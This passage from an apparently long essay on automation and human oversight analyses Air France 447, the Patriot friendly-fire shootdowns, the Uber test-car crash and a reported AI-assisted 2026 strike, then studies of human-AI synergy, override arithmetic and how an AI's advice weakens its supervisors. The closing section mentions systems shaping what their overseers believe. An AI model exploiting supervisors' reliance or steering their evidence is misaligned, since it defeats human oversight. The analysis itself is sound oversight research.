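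The captain had gone to rest about ten minutes before the trouble began. One co-pilot, with 2,936 flying hours, was at the controls, and a second, with 6,547 hours, was monitoring.

1. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed on the left-hand display dropped from about 275 knots to 60. The autopilot and the automatic throttle disconnected, and the flight computers switched to a reduced set of control rules that no longer prevents a stall.
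2. The flying pilot took over and pulled the nose up, to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft began to climb steeply, which cost it speed.
3. The monitoring pilot said that they had lost the speeds, and started reading out fault messages. He noticed the climb and told his colleague several times to descend. The flying pilot lowered the nose, but not by enough to stop climbing.
4. Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, a stall warning began to sound, and it continued for 54 seconds. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift, and the cure is to lower the nose. The flying pilot applied full power and kept pulling up.
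5. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the disconnection. The aircraft was soon falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. None of the three pilots ever said that it had stalled.

The aircraft had three separate sources of airspeed, but their probes were all flying through the same ice, so in that cloud three sources gave little more protection than one. If each source failed independently on one flight in 1,000, all three would fail together on only one flight in a billion.

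Other aircraft systems besides the probes contributed to the accident. The flight computers had detected that the airspeeds were inconsistent, but the screen listed only the consequences, such as the lost autothrottle, and not the cause. Another alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning. The cross-shaped guide on the pilots' displays disappeared and reappeared several times, and at one point it indicated a climb. The BEA thinks the flying pilot may have followed it.

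The stall warning became misleading, though probably too late to matter. It depended on a measurement that the computers rejected whenever the indicated speed fell below 60 knots, so the warning stopped in the deepest part of the stall. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. At least twice he responded by pulling up, which silenced it.

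The crew lost control of the flight path and then did not recognise the stall. The out-of-the-loop problem partly explains this, but the pilots' training also mattered. Neither co-pilot had practised flying by hand or handling unreliable airspeed at high altitude. Their stall exercises had taken place at low altitude, with a warning they expected. Their recent simulator session on unreliable airspeed had produced no fault messages, whereas the real event produced a long series of them.

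Other crews had also struggled in the earlier airspeed failures that the BEA studied. None had carried out the emergency manoeuvre for such a failure, and almost every crew that heard a stall warning thought it was irrelevant. Their flights ended safely because they hadn't strayed far from their flight paths. Airbus, Air France and the regulators saw the safe outcomes, knew that a procedure existed, and decided that the risk was under control. That decision joined the machine's failure to the crew's, because the safety plan relied on pilots to diagnose the fault and apply the procedure, and nobody had noticed that they weren't doing so.

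If the pilots had held the nose and power steady for a minute, they would probably have got their instruments back and had an uneventful flight. Even under the reduced control rules, the aircraft would have stayed roughly level without any pull on the stick, and it needed only gentle corrections to keep its wings level. The left display showed wrong speeds for 29 seconds, and the right display for at most 61.

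Better probes would also have prevented this accident. Air France had begun fitting a new type, and finished refitting its first aircraft the day before flight 447 took off. But ice is only one possible cause of an autopilot disconnecting. Training pilots to take over unexpectedly at cruising altitude would have prepared them for the other causes as well, so it seems the more valuable change.

### The Patriot shootdowns

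The autopilot on flight 447 disconnected, leaving the crew to fly the plane themselves. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot missile systems misidentified friendly aircraft as threats, and the soldiers operating them had very little time to override the error.

Patriot is a US ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its radar tracks an object and its computers classify it. The crew can then decide whether to fire, or can leave the system in a mode that fires automatically. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that Patriots appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during the invasion. They also shot down a British and an American fighter, killing three aircrew. They mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed a Patriot radar in response.

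The fullest public account of any of these incidents is a British Ministry of Defence inquiry, published in 2004, into the loss of a Royal Air Force Tornado on 23 March. The aircraft was returning to its base in Kuwait. Its transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had probably failed without the crew knowing. The Patriot's computers classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so it appeared to be heading for the soldiers operating the Patriot. The rules for this classification were broad because the designers had written them to cover missiles from all over the world.

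The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the soldiers had a poor view of what else was in the sky. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The army had trained them to deal quickly with threats, with less attention to spotting false alarms, and they fired. The investigators thought that if the soldiers had waited, the computers would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

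An American pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died on 2 April. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the army had responded to the earlier incidents by keeping launchers on standby, so that a person would have to act before anything fired. When a nonexistent ballistic missile appeared on the screens, a commander ordered a battery to ready its launchers. The battery was still in automatic mode, so readying the launchers fired them. The safeguard had added a human step, but the person taking it didn't know it would fire the launchers, which is close to what Perrow meant by interactive complexity.

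These classification errors were probably rare, but they could still have made up a large share of the missiles reported, because friendly sorties far outnumbered enemy missiles. The US Air Force counted about 41,000 coalition sorties in the main weeks of the war. If the Patriot system had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have reported about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. Nearly a third of the "missiles" on the screens would have been friendly aircraft, even though the system was right about aircraft 99.99% of the time. A crew that has learned to trust the classification because it is nearly always right would be badly prepared for such a high share of false alarms.

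A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, examined the incidents, but its full report is classified. SpaceNews reports that the causes given in the published summary include identification systems that performed poorly and the lack of any way to combine the Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. The summary also says that the Patriots had too much autonomy and that the troops should have had a larger role in choosing targets.

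It would be unfair to blame the soldiers for much of this. In the Tornado case they accepted a wrong classification, but they had no second source to check it against, and waiting would have been the wrong choice if the missile had been real. The army made the decisive choice when it used a largely automatic system, suited to a heavy missile attack, where there were thousands of friendly aircraft for every enemy missile.

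The soldiers needed information from sources other than their own screen. A working connection to other radars, or to a headquarters that knew where the Tornado was, would have given them a reason to doubt what the screen showed. More human control would not have been enough, because a person looking at the same screen with the same minute to decide would often reach the same answer.

### The Uber test car

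On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. An employee sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published the official account, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

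| Seconds before impact | What the driving system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected the woman and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Reclassified her as an unknown object, standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" |
| 2.6 | Reclassified her as a bicycle, at first standing still and then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Reclassified her as an unknown object, partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer round her |
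| 1.2 | Reclassified her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognised an emergency, and began a one-second pause |
| 0.2 | Ended the pause, sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

The changing labels did so much damage because the software predicted an object's path partly from its past positions, but discarded those positions whenever the label changed. It therefore kept treating a person walking steadily across the road as a new object with no direction of travel. Larwood and colleagues would call the classifier unstable, and here the next component made the instability worse. That component could have damped the instability by keeping the record of her movement when the label changed, and Uber later changed the software to do this. The software also wasn't designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

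Uber's engineers had added the one-second pause because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The pause gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert her when it began. If braking within the car's set limits could no longer prevent a crash after the pause, the software would not brake hard to soften the impact.

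By a rough calculation, full braking from the start of that one-second pause would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 20 and given the woman slightly longer to get clear. The car was travelling at 43 mph, or about 19 metres a second, and was roughly 22 metres from her when the pause began. Police found that it could stop in about 21 metres on that road. The calculation allows a third of a second for the brakes to take hold.

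The operator could have done much better than that. She had driven this route in automated mode 73 times before, and her phone was streaming a television show. She had spent 34% of the 31.5 minutes the car had been moving on public roads looking down towards where the phone lay. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash, when the woman ahead was about 107 metres away and in clear view, and did not look up until about one second before it. If she had been watching the road, she would have had more than 50 metres in which to stop, even with a slow reaction time of two and a half seconds.

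Uber made several decisions that made the car's safety depend on her. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people. Uber then had one person do both jobs, saying that a new tablet had made note-taking easier, and the change let it put more cars on the road. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors seldom watched the recordings unless someone reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phones, which suggests that many more were breaking it.

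The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank competing commands. When Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system active, the car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 versions and hit her at under 10 mph in the others, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Uber and Volvo solved the technical problem within nine months of the crash.

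The NTSB names the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing one, because it found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. But the company's decisions better explain why nothing else stopped the car. The engineers could justify weak emergency braking because a person was there to brake, and that person could look away because the car nearly always drove itself. Each safeguard had become a reason to do without the other, which is a clear example of Sagan's problem with redundancy.

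A watchful operator, the Volvo's own brakes, or software that kept track of which way the woman was walking would probably have been enough to save her life. A second employee would have been less certain to help, since Skitka's crews gained little from a second member. That employee might also have been looking at a screen when the woman stepped out. But a colleague in the next seat would probably have discouraged the operator from watching television at the wheel for half an hour.

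### Warnings before the accidents

In all three cases, someone knew about the problem beforehand. Airlines and regulators had been exchanging information about iced-up probes for some time. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the Defense Science Board's task force called the fault behind the shootdowns "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had been determined enough to fix it properly. Uber taught its operators to expect people crossing in the middle of the road, but the software it tested on the same streets did not account for them.

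This counts against Perrow's strongest claim, that accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems come mainly from combinations nobody could foresee. If that were true, investigators should often find no warning. The record fits the carrier researchers' view better, since they stress that reliable organisations take small failures seriously. The Uber crash is hardly a case of interactive complexity, because each part did what its designers intended and an outsider could have predicted the result.

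But hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Investigators work back from an accident, and they don't count similar warnings that no accident followed. The BEA notes that the French regulator received so many safety reports, varying so much in seriousness, that it had trouble picking out the ones that mattered. Three famous accidents are also a poor sample, because people tend to choose them for the lessons they seem to teach.

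Perrow is more convincing about what happens once things have begun to go wrong. The flight 447 pilots had 46 seconds before the long stall warning, the Patriot crew had about a minute, and Uber's operator had less than six seconds. In a loosely coupled system, the same mistakes would have done little harm because somebody would have had time to correct them. The flight 447 pilots could stretch, in Woods's sense, by fetching the captain, but by the time he arrived, the aircraft was falling and they couldn't tell him why. So the carriers' habits look like the best hope of preventing such accidents, but when prevention fails, a crew's ability to recover depends on how much slack the system has.

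### The strike on a school in Minab

A more recent case may belong with these three, but nobody can yet say so with confidence. During the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. US forces were using Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, which helped them hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports that cite US officials and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

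Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to a September 2026 report in Outlook India. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time of the strike. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

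Comparing the pace of a thousand targets in a day with the Patriot crew's minute requires knowing how many people reviewed targets and how long they spent on each. The average of one target every 86 seconds doesn't show either. An old map could also have led to the same strike without AI. To separate over-reliance from bad intelligence, the findings would have to show where the wrong information about the school entered the process, whether the reviewers could have seen that it was out of date, and what happened to the warnings.

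## When a human-AI team does better than either alone

Most organisations that pair a person with an AI system expect the pair to do better than either would alone. Whether the pair succeeds depends partly on what it is compared with, and Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) distinguish two standards in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* A team achieves augmentation if it does better than the person alone, and synergy if it also does better than the AI alone.

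Suppose a nurse judges 80% of patients correctly alone and 85% with the early-warning score, so the score has augmented her. If the score alone is right about 90% of patients, the pair has no synergy, and the hospital would get more correct judgements by always following the score.

Augmentation is a reasonable standard where leaving the decision to a machine would be illegal or unwise. Elsewhere it can mislead buyers, because a vendor can truthfully advertise that doctors perform better with its product even if the product alone outperforms doctors who use it.

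### Right and wrong overrides

The difference between the two standards is easiest to see in a task with two possible answers, such as whether a patient needs a doctor tonight. The AI gives an answer, and the person follows it or overrides it. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *c* the share of its correct advice that the person follows, and *w* the share of its wrong advice that the person overrides. With only two answers, overriding a wrong one always produces the right one, so

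team accuracy = a × c + (1 − a) × w

If the AI is right 90% of the time, and the person follows 95% of its correct advice and overrides 40% of its wrong advice, the team scores

0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.855 + 0.040 = 0.895.

Over 1,000 cases, the person corrects 40 of the AI's 100 errors and changes 45 of its 900 correct answers to wrong ones. The team gets five fewer cases right than the AI alone, even though a supervisor who catches four errors in ten and rarely rejects good advice sounds competent.

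For the team to beat the AI, a × c + (1 − a) × w must be greater than *a*. Subtracting a × c from both sides gives

(1 − a) × w > a × (1 − c)

A human-AI team is more accurate than the AI alone if the person corrects the AI in more cases than they spoil a correct answer. For synergy, the team must also beat the person alone, which follows if the AI is the more accurate of the two.

The requirement gets harder to meet as the AI improves, because the person has fewer errors to correct and more chances to replace a right answer with a wrong one. The next table assumes the person always catches 40% of the AI's errors.

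| AI's accuracy | Errors the person corrects per 1,000 cases | Share of correct advice the person can reject before the team falls below the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 120 | 17.1% |
| 80% | 80 | 10.0% |
| 90% | 40 | 4.4% |
| 95% | 20 | 2.1% |
| 99% | 4 | 0.4% |

A person who wrongly rejects just one in 200 correct answers from an AI that is 99% accurate makes the team less accurate than the AI alone.

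Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove the same condition without assumptions about how people reach their decisions. They assume only that the AI is more accurate than the person and that the team never abandons an answer both agree on. They then looked for synergy in data from seven clinical studies in which doctors gave their own diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision. The last two columns count the times doctors kept their own answer when the AI disagreed.

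| Material | Doctors alone | AI alone | Together | Kept own answer, rightly | Kept own answer, wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Colonoscopy videos (bleeding) | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Capsule videos of the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
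| Bowel videos (colitis) | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Bowel videos (colorectal lesions) | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |

All seven teams did better than the doctors alone, but only the last three also did better than the AI alone. In those three, the doctors working alone were slightly more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI was more accurate, and the doctors were wrong more often than right when they rejected its advice.

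Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI erodes people's willingness to correct it, but their own counts suggest that doctors lost synergy mainly through under-reliance. In the four studies without synergy, doctors who started with the right answer kept it against wrong advice 85% to 91% of the time, so they were not deferring much. When they started with a wrong answer and the AI was right, they kept the wrong one 59% to 84% of the time. They had committed to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice, which may have made them reluctant to drop it. A nurse who sees the score before forming an opinion could easily rely on it too much.

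### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro and her colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology looked for synergy across the published research. They started with 5,126 papers and kept 74 that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. These papers, published between January 2020 and June 2023, reported 106 experiments with 370 comparisons. To put different tasks on one scale, they used Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the results.

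On average, the teams scored 0.64 above the people alone and 0.23 below the better member alone. AI therefore usually helped people, but an organisation that cared only about the measured result would have done better to use only the better member.

| Comparisons with the team's best member | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Person better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
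| AI better than the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Choosing among set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Parts of the task divided in advance | +0.22 | −0.42 to 0.87 |

The team's result depended most on whether the people or the AI did better alone. This is partly because a better AI leaves fewer errors for people to correct, but that can't be the whole explanation. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same set-up for several tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on each. People alone identified 55% of fake hotel reviews correctly, and with the AI they reached 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. On bird pictures, people alone scored 81% and the team scored 90%. The AI left 27 errors per 100 cases in both tasks, so the room for improvement was the same. To reach 90% on the bird pictures,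 people must have corrected at least 17 of those 27 errors.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising wrong advice about it. That fits the results for the bird and hotel-review tasks. This pattern makes supervision harder, because organisations most want to hand over the tasks at which AI is better than their staff, and on those tasks their staff are least able to tell when the AI is wrong.

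The average doesn't reliably predict how any particular team will perform. About 98% of the variation between the results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, and the factors in the table explain only part of it. The studies also exclude tasks that neither a person nor an AI can do alone, where teamwork might help most. But AI has become much more capable since June 2023, so people are now worse than the AI at more tasks. If the pattern still holds, similar experiments today would show less synergy in decisions.

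Creative work may be an exception. Only 34 of the comparisons involved it, and their average gain could be due to chance, though the difference from decision tasks was statistically significant. The difference is probably because writing a report or designing a poster combines parts that need a person's knowledge with routine parts that AI does well, so the person and the AI can partly divide the work. In most of the decision experiments, each made the whole decision and the person then chose between the two answers.

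Conversation also lets a person work out an answer with an AI, as well as choose between its answer and their own. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people answered questions alone and with the help of a language model. GPT-4o alone got 71% right, which was better than the average person, and people working with it did better still. They improved even on questions that GPT-4o could not solve alone. The override formula can't account for that result, because it covers only accepting or rejecting a finished answer. Someone who asks for a definition, spots a mistake in the second step and tries again can reach an answer that neither the person nor the model had at the start. Access to a conversation doesn't guarantee this benefit, though. In the GPT-4 trial that Sánchez describes, the model barely helped the doctors.

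### Counting the same evidence twice

In another large study, hundreds of radiologists gained nothing on average from an AI that alone outperformed about three-quarters of them. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* summarises a discussion with Alex Moehring, a Purdue University economist who worked on the study. The radiologists changed their assessments in response to the AI's predictions, but gave those predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also treated the predictions as fresh evidence, although these came largely from the same images they had just examined.

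A nurse could make the second mistake with a patient whose pulse is racing because he has just walked back from the bathroom. The pulse worries her, and then she sees a high score, which seems to confirm her worry. But the score is high because of the pulse, so she is counting one piece of evidence twice.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models this mistake mathematically. When a person and an AI share much of their information, a weak AI makes the person worse, because double-counting the shared information does more harm than the AI's small contribution can offset. A very strong AI does better without the person. The team can do better than either alone only when the AI's strength is between these extremes, and this range narrows from both ends as they share more information. If they share less than half of their information, even a weak AI can help, and the team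 does better than either alone until the AI is good enough to replace the person.

This gives a hospital a reason not to choose the most accurate software. Moehring argues that a slightly weaker AI can make a better team if its designers train it on information the person doesn't have. A nurse would learn more from a score built from six hours of overnight readings than from one that mostly repeats what she can see at the bedside, even if the second were a little more accurate alone. But the argument depends on her going to the bedside. If she will follow the score whatever it shows, the hospital should buy the more accurate one.

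### Explanations and feedback

Vaccaro and colleagues found no clear benefit from showing people an explanation of the AI's advice, one of the most popular remedies for poor reliance. A later analysis of the same 74 papers, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026), suggests that explanations may need to be combined with feedback that gives participants the correct answer after each case. Only ten of the papers included experiments with such feedback. The typical study gave people about 30 cases in one session, without practice or feedback, so they had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable.

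| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| AI's advice came with an explanation | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

The figures are again differences from the team's best member, with 95% intervals. Teams did clearly worse than their best member with explanations but no feedback. They appeared to do better with both, but the interval includes zero. Feedback made no detectable difference when the AI gave no explanation.

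Berger and colleagues also report Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. The factor in favour of feedback making a difference was 21 for studies with explanations, which is usually considered strong evidence, but only 2.36 for all the studies together. The intervals are less convincing than the factor of 21, because the gap between explanations with and without feedback was estimated at 0.60 but could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 0.94. Only 24 comparisons combined explanations with feedback.

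The finding is also a correlation. None of the original studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as having tasks that are easier to learn. The direction of the effect stayed the same when Berger and colleagues adjusted for other features of the studies one at a time, but they couldn't adjust for features nobody recorded. They say that only experiments that vary feedback directly can show cause and effect.

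An explanation can make advice more convincing whether or not the advice is right. But it is still reasonable to expect explanations to help people who later find out the outcome, because they can learn which explanations tend to accompany mistakes. For example, a screen might show a nurse that a low score rests mainly on a slow pulse. If she finds out the next day that several such patients on beta blockers got worse, she knows to check for beta blockers the next time she sees that explanation.

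This would be harder to arrange in hospitals than in laboratories. Feedback on a ward arrives late and depends partly on what the staff did. When the nurse calls a doctor about a high score and the patient recovers, she can't tell whether the score was a false alarm or the treatment worked. Regular reviews of past cases, particularly those in which her judgment differed from the score, could provide some of the missing feedback.

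### Nurses with good and misleading predictions

An average can look healthy while the team does terribly on the cases where its AI is wrong. David Woods, the researcher behind the idea of graceful extensibility, tested this with his colleagues Morey and Rayo. They describe the study in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). They asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to review ten past cases from intensive care and rate their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. The participants worked with four kinds of display:

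- the patient's data without any AI
- an AI's estimate of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention
- the data with AI annotations marking what seemed relevant
- the estimate and the annotations together

Participants did well if they rated emergency patients as more worrying than the others. They did 53% to 67% better at this than without AI when the AI's predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading.

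This measure can fall by more than 100% because it tracks the gap between nurses' ratings of emergency patients and their ratings of other patients. If a nurse without AI gives emergency patients an average rating of 7 and the others 4, the gap is 3 points. A 60% improvement would widen it to 4.8. A 100% fall would close it, so she would rate the two groups the same on average. A 120% fall would reverse it, leaving her slightly more worried about the patients who were safe.

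The AI did badly on some cases that participants found easy when they worked alone. In principle, they could have overridden it on those cases, but they did not reliably recognise when it was wrong, and its misleading predictions cancelled their advantage. Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference. Annotations alone had similar but weaker effects, both helpful and harmful, even though they left participants to reach their own conclusions.

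The results apply much better to students than to experienced nurses, who made up fewer than 3% of the participants. Participants also worked only from records, so they could not check a prediction by looking at the patient, which is one of the best ways for a nurse to discover that it is wrong. The results may therefore exaggerate the harm on a well-staffed ward, but they could be about right for a nurse who has no time to check on patients.

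Simple arithmetic shows how an average would hide the problem. Take the midpoints of the two ranges, a 60% gain and a 108% loss, and suppose that the AI gives the worst kind of prediction for one patient in 20 and the best kind for everyone else. The average effect is

0.95 × 60 − 0.05 × 108 = 51.6,

or an improvement of about 52%. The hospital would probably be delighted, although for one patient in 20 its nurses could no longer tell an emergency from a false alarm. A small trial might not reveal this at all, because a random sample of ten patients would contain none of the misleading cases about 60% of the time.

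Morey, Rayo and Woods developed Joint Activity Testing, in which testers deliberately choose cases where the AI does well, moderately and badly. They give these cases to people with and without the AI and report the results for each kind separately. A hospital can then see how quickly its nurses' judgement declines as the predictions get worse. Two systems with the same average results may differ greatly in this decline, and the one whose users cope better with its mistakes is usually safer to buy.

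The method is slower and more expensive than testing an algorithm by itself. Because the testers select the cases, the hospital needs its own records to estimate how often the misleading ones occur. In AI Frontiers, Morey, Rayo and Woods also warn against simply patching each failure that a test reveals, since no set of tests covers every situation. They would prefer evaluations that help staff recognise and recover from failures nobody predicted.

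### Dividing the work in breast screening

The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) is among the best evidence that a human-AI team can improve on ordinary practice. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, software gave each mammogram a risk score, then one radiologist read most of the scans and two read those with the highest scores.

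Radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, according to Sánchez. They also did 44% less reading. If standard practice means two readings per scan, that leaves about 1.1 per scan with AI. In an interim analysis, the false alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups.

Finding more cancers isn't always good for patients, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. The trial therefore also counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. The AI-supported group had 1.55 per 1,000 women, and the standard group had 1.76. This showed that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse, but the apparent improvement could be due to chance. Per 100,000 women, the software helped find about 140 extra cancers, while interval cancers fell by only about 21. Some of the remaining extra cancers may just have been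 found one screening early, and others may never have needed treatment. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses.

In most of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, the AI gave advice on a case and the person decided whether to take it, so any benefit depended on how well the person judged the advice. In MASAI, the software also determined how much human attention each scan received, which let radiologists spend their second readings on the women most likely to have cancer. That part of the benefit doesn't require anyone to recognise a wrong suggestion.

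A made-up example shows how sorting cases by the AI's confidence can make a team more accurate than either member alone. An AI handles 1,000 cases and gets 900 right. It is confident in 800 of the 1,000 and gets 784 of those right, but it gets only 116 of the other 200 right. A doctor is right on 80% of the cases in each group.

| Arrangement | Correct out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Doctor decides every case | 800 |
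| AI decides every case | 900 |
| AI decides the 800 confident cases, doctor decides the other 200 | 944 |

The doctor is less accurate than the AI overall and never assesses its advice, yet the team does better than either alone. This is because the AI's confidence distinguishes well between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong, which the agents' confidence scores in *AI, Take the Wheel* largely did not do.

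Sorting is also risky, because nobody sees the 16 errors among the confident cases. The man on the beta blocker would probably be one of them. MASAI limited this risk by having at least one radiologist read every scan. That takes more of radiologists' time than letting the AI clear the low-risk scans alone. A radiologist who reads thousands of scans labelled low-risk may well become complacent, but may still catch a mistake that the AI made with confidence.

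The trial doesn't show how much of the gain came from sorting, because the radiologists also received advice from the software, which showed them risk scores and marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk scans. MASAI demonstrated augmentation, since one radiologist with AI usually did the work of two and found more cancers. But the trial had no group in which the AI read the scans alone, so whether the team also beat its software is unknown. In Vaccaro and colleagues' collection, the three experiments that divided a task in advance had a positive average effect, but they provided only four comparisons, too few to settle the question.

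### What a person adds to a more accurate AI

The question of what the person contributes has become more pressing in diagnosis. On 22 October 2026 Microsoft published results in *Science* for MAI-DxO, a system that asks for information, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as it works through a case. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

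These cases were simulations, and the physicians worked without the specialists they might consult in a hospital, so the results don't show that patients would do better. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes a separate study from April, in which an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors. That study included cases of real patients whom a Boston emergency department had already treated.

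A rough calculation gives a ceiling on what a doctor could add to MAI-DxO on the difficult cases. A wrong diagnosis now has many possible replacements, so the doctor must find the right one as well as reject the wrong one. Suppose, generously, that doctors are as good at the 17% of cases the system gets wrong as at the rest, and solve 36% of them. If they also recognised every such case and never rejected a correct diagnosis, the team would score

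0.83 + 0.17 × 0.36 = 0.89.

That six-point improvement would be valuable, but it would disappear if the doctors wrongly overruled about 7% of the system's correct diagnoses. The largest achievable improvement is probably smaller, because the cases the system gets wrong are likely to be hard for doctors too.

The calculation assumes that the doctor and the system have the same information, which is the assumption most likely to fail in a hospital. In a simulated case, someone has already examined the patient and recorded the findings. On the ward, someone has to notice that a patient looks grey, ask why he feels odd, and decide that the answer is worth recording. A doctor may contribute most by supplying these observations before the system reaches its conclusion, which may improve the result even if she never overrules a diagnosis.

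People can also check whether a system works as well in their own hospital as it did in its tests. Sánchez cites an independent check of a sepsis model that hospitals were already using. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model ranked the patient with sepsis as higher risk only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This kind of check is a job for the organisation because it requires comparing many patients' records. A nurse checking one score at a time would be unlikely to discover the problem.

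For some narrow tasks, a human reader may add too little to be worthwhile. In a trial with 900 diabetic patients that Sánchez describes, an autonomous system screened for eye disease without a specialist checking its readings. It detected 87.2% of patients with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it, which met the targets agreed with the American regulator. A clinic that can't get a specialist to read the images loses little by using such a system, as long as someone treats the patients it identifies.

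Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will use MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments. That should show how each does with real patients. To find out what a doctor adds, the researchers would also need a group in which doctors see the system's diagnosis before making their own. If that group did worse than the system alone, doctors would get more diagnoses right by deferring to it, though a doctor who always defers may no longer be supervising it.

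## When a system's advice weakens its supervisor

A doctor who is willing to reject an AI system's diagnoses may still catch very few of its errors if the system has already shaped what she believes about the patient. A supervisor is independent of a system to the extent that she judges its output using evidence the system did not select or influence. She can read the system's advice and still be independent, as the nurse is when she reads a low score and then goes to look at the patient.

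### What independence is worth

Suppose an AI errs in 5% of cases, and a supervisor working from her own evidence misses 20% of those errors. The share of cases in which an error gets through is

0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, or 1%.

Now suppose the AI also supplies the evidence she uses to check it, and she misses 80% of its errors. The share becomes

0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04, or 4%.

Four times as many errors get through, although the AI is as accurate as before, so a hospital that tested only the software would find nothing wrong. The hospital would need an AI that errs in only 1.25% of cases to bring the rate of uncaught errors back to 1% with the weakened supervisor.

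Adding supervisors helps a great deal if they are independent, but hardly at all otherwise. The next table shows the share of cases in which an error gets past everyone.

| Supervisors | Own evidence, each misses 20% | AI's evidence, each misses 80%, lapses unrelated | AI's evidence, all miss the same 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 3.2% | 4% |
| 3 | 0.04% | 2.6% | 4% |

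The jump from 20% to 80% is invented, and real effects vary widely. Having an aid made Skitka's students far more likely to miss an event it didn't announce. Seeing wrong suggestions had a much smaller effect on the Spanish family doctors, which may have been due to chance.

### Six kinds of influence

Advice can mislead a supervisor in at least six ways. Some occur only when a person or the system is trying to change what she believes, but most do not require intent.

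| Influence | What happens | Needs intent? | Workplace example |
|---|---|---|---|
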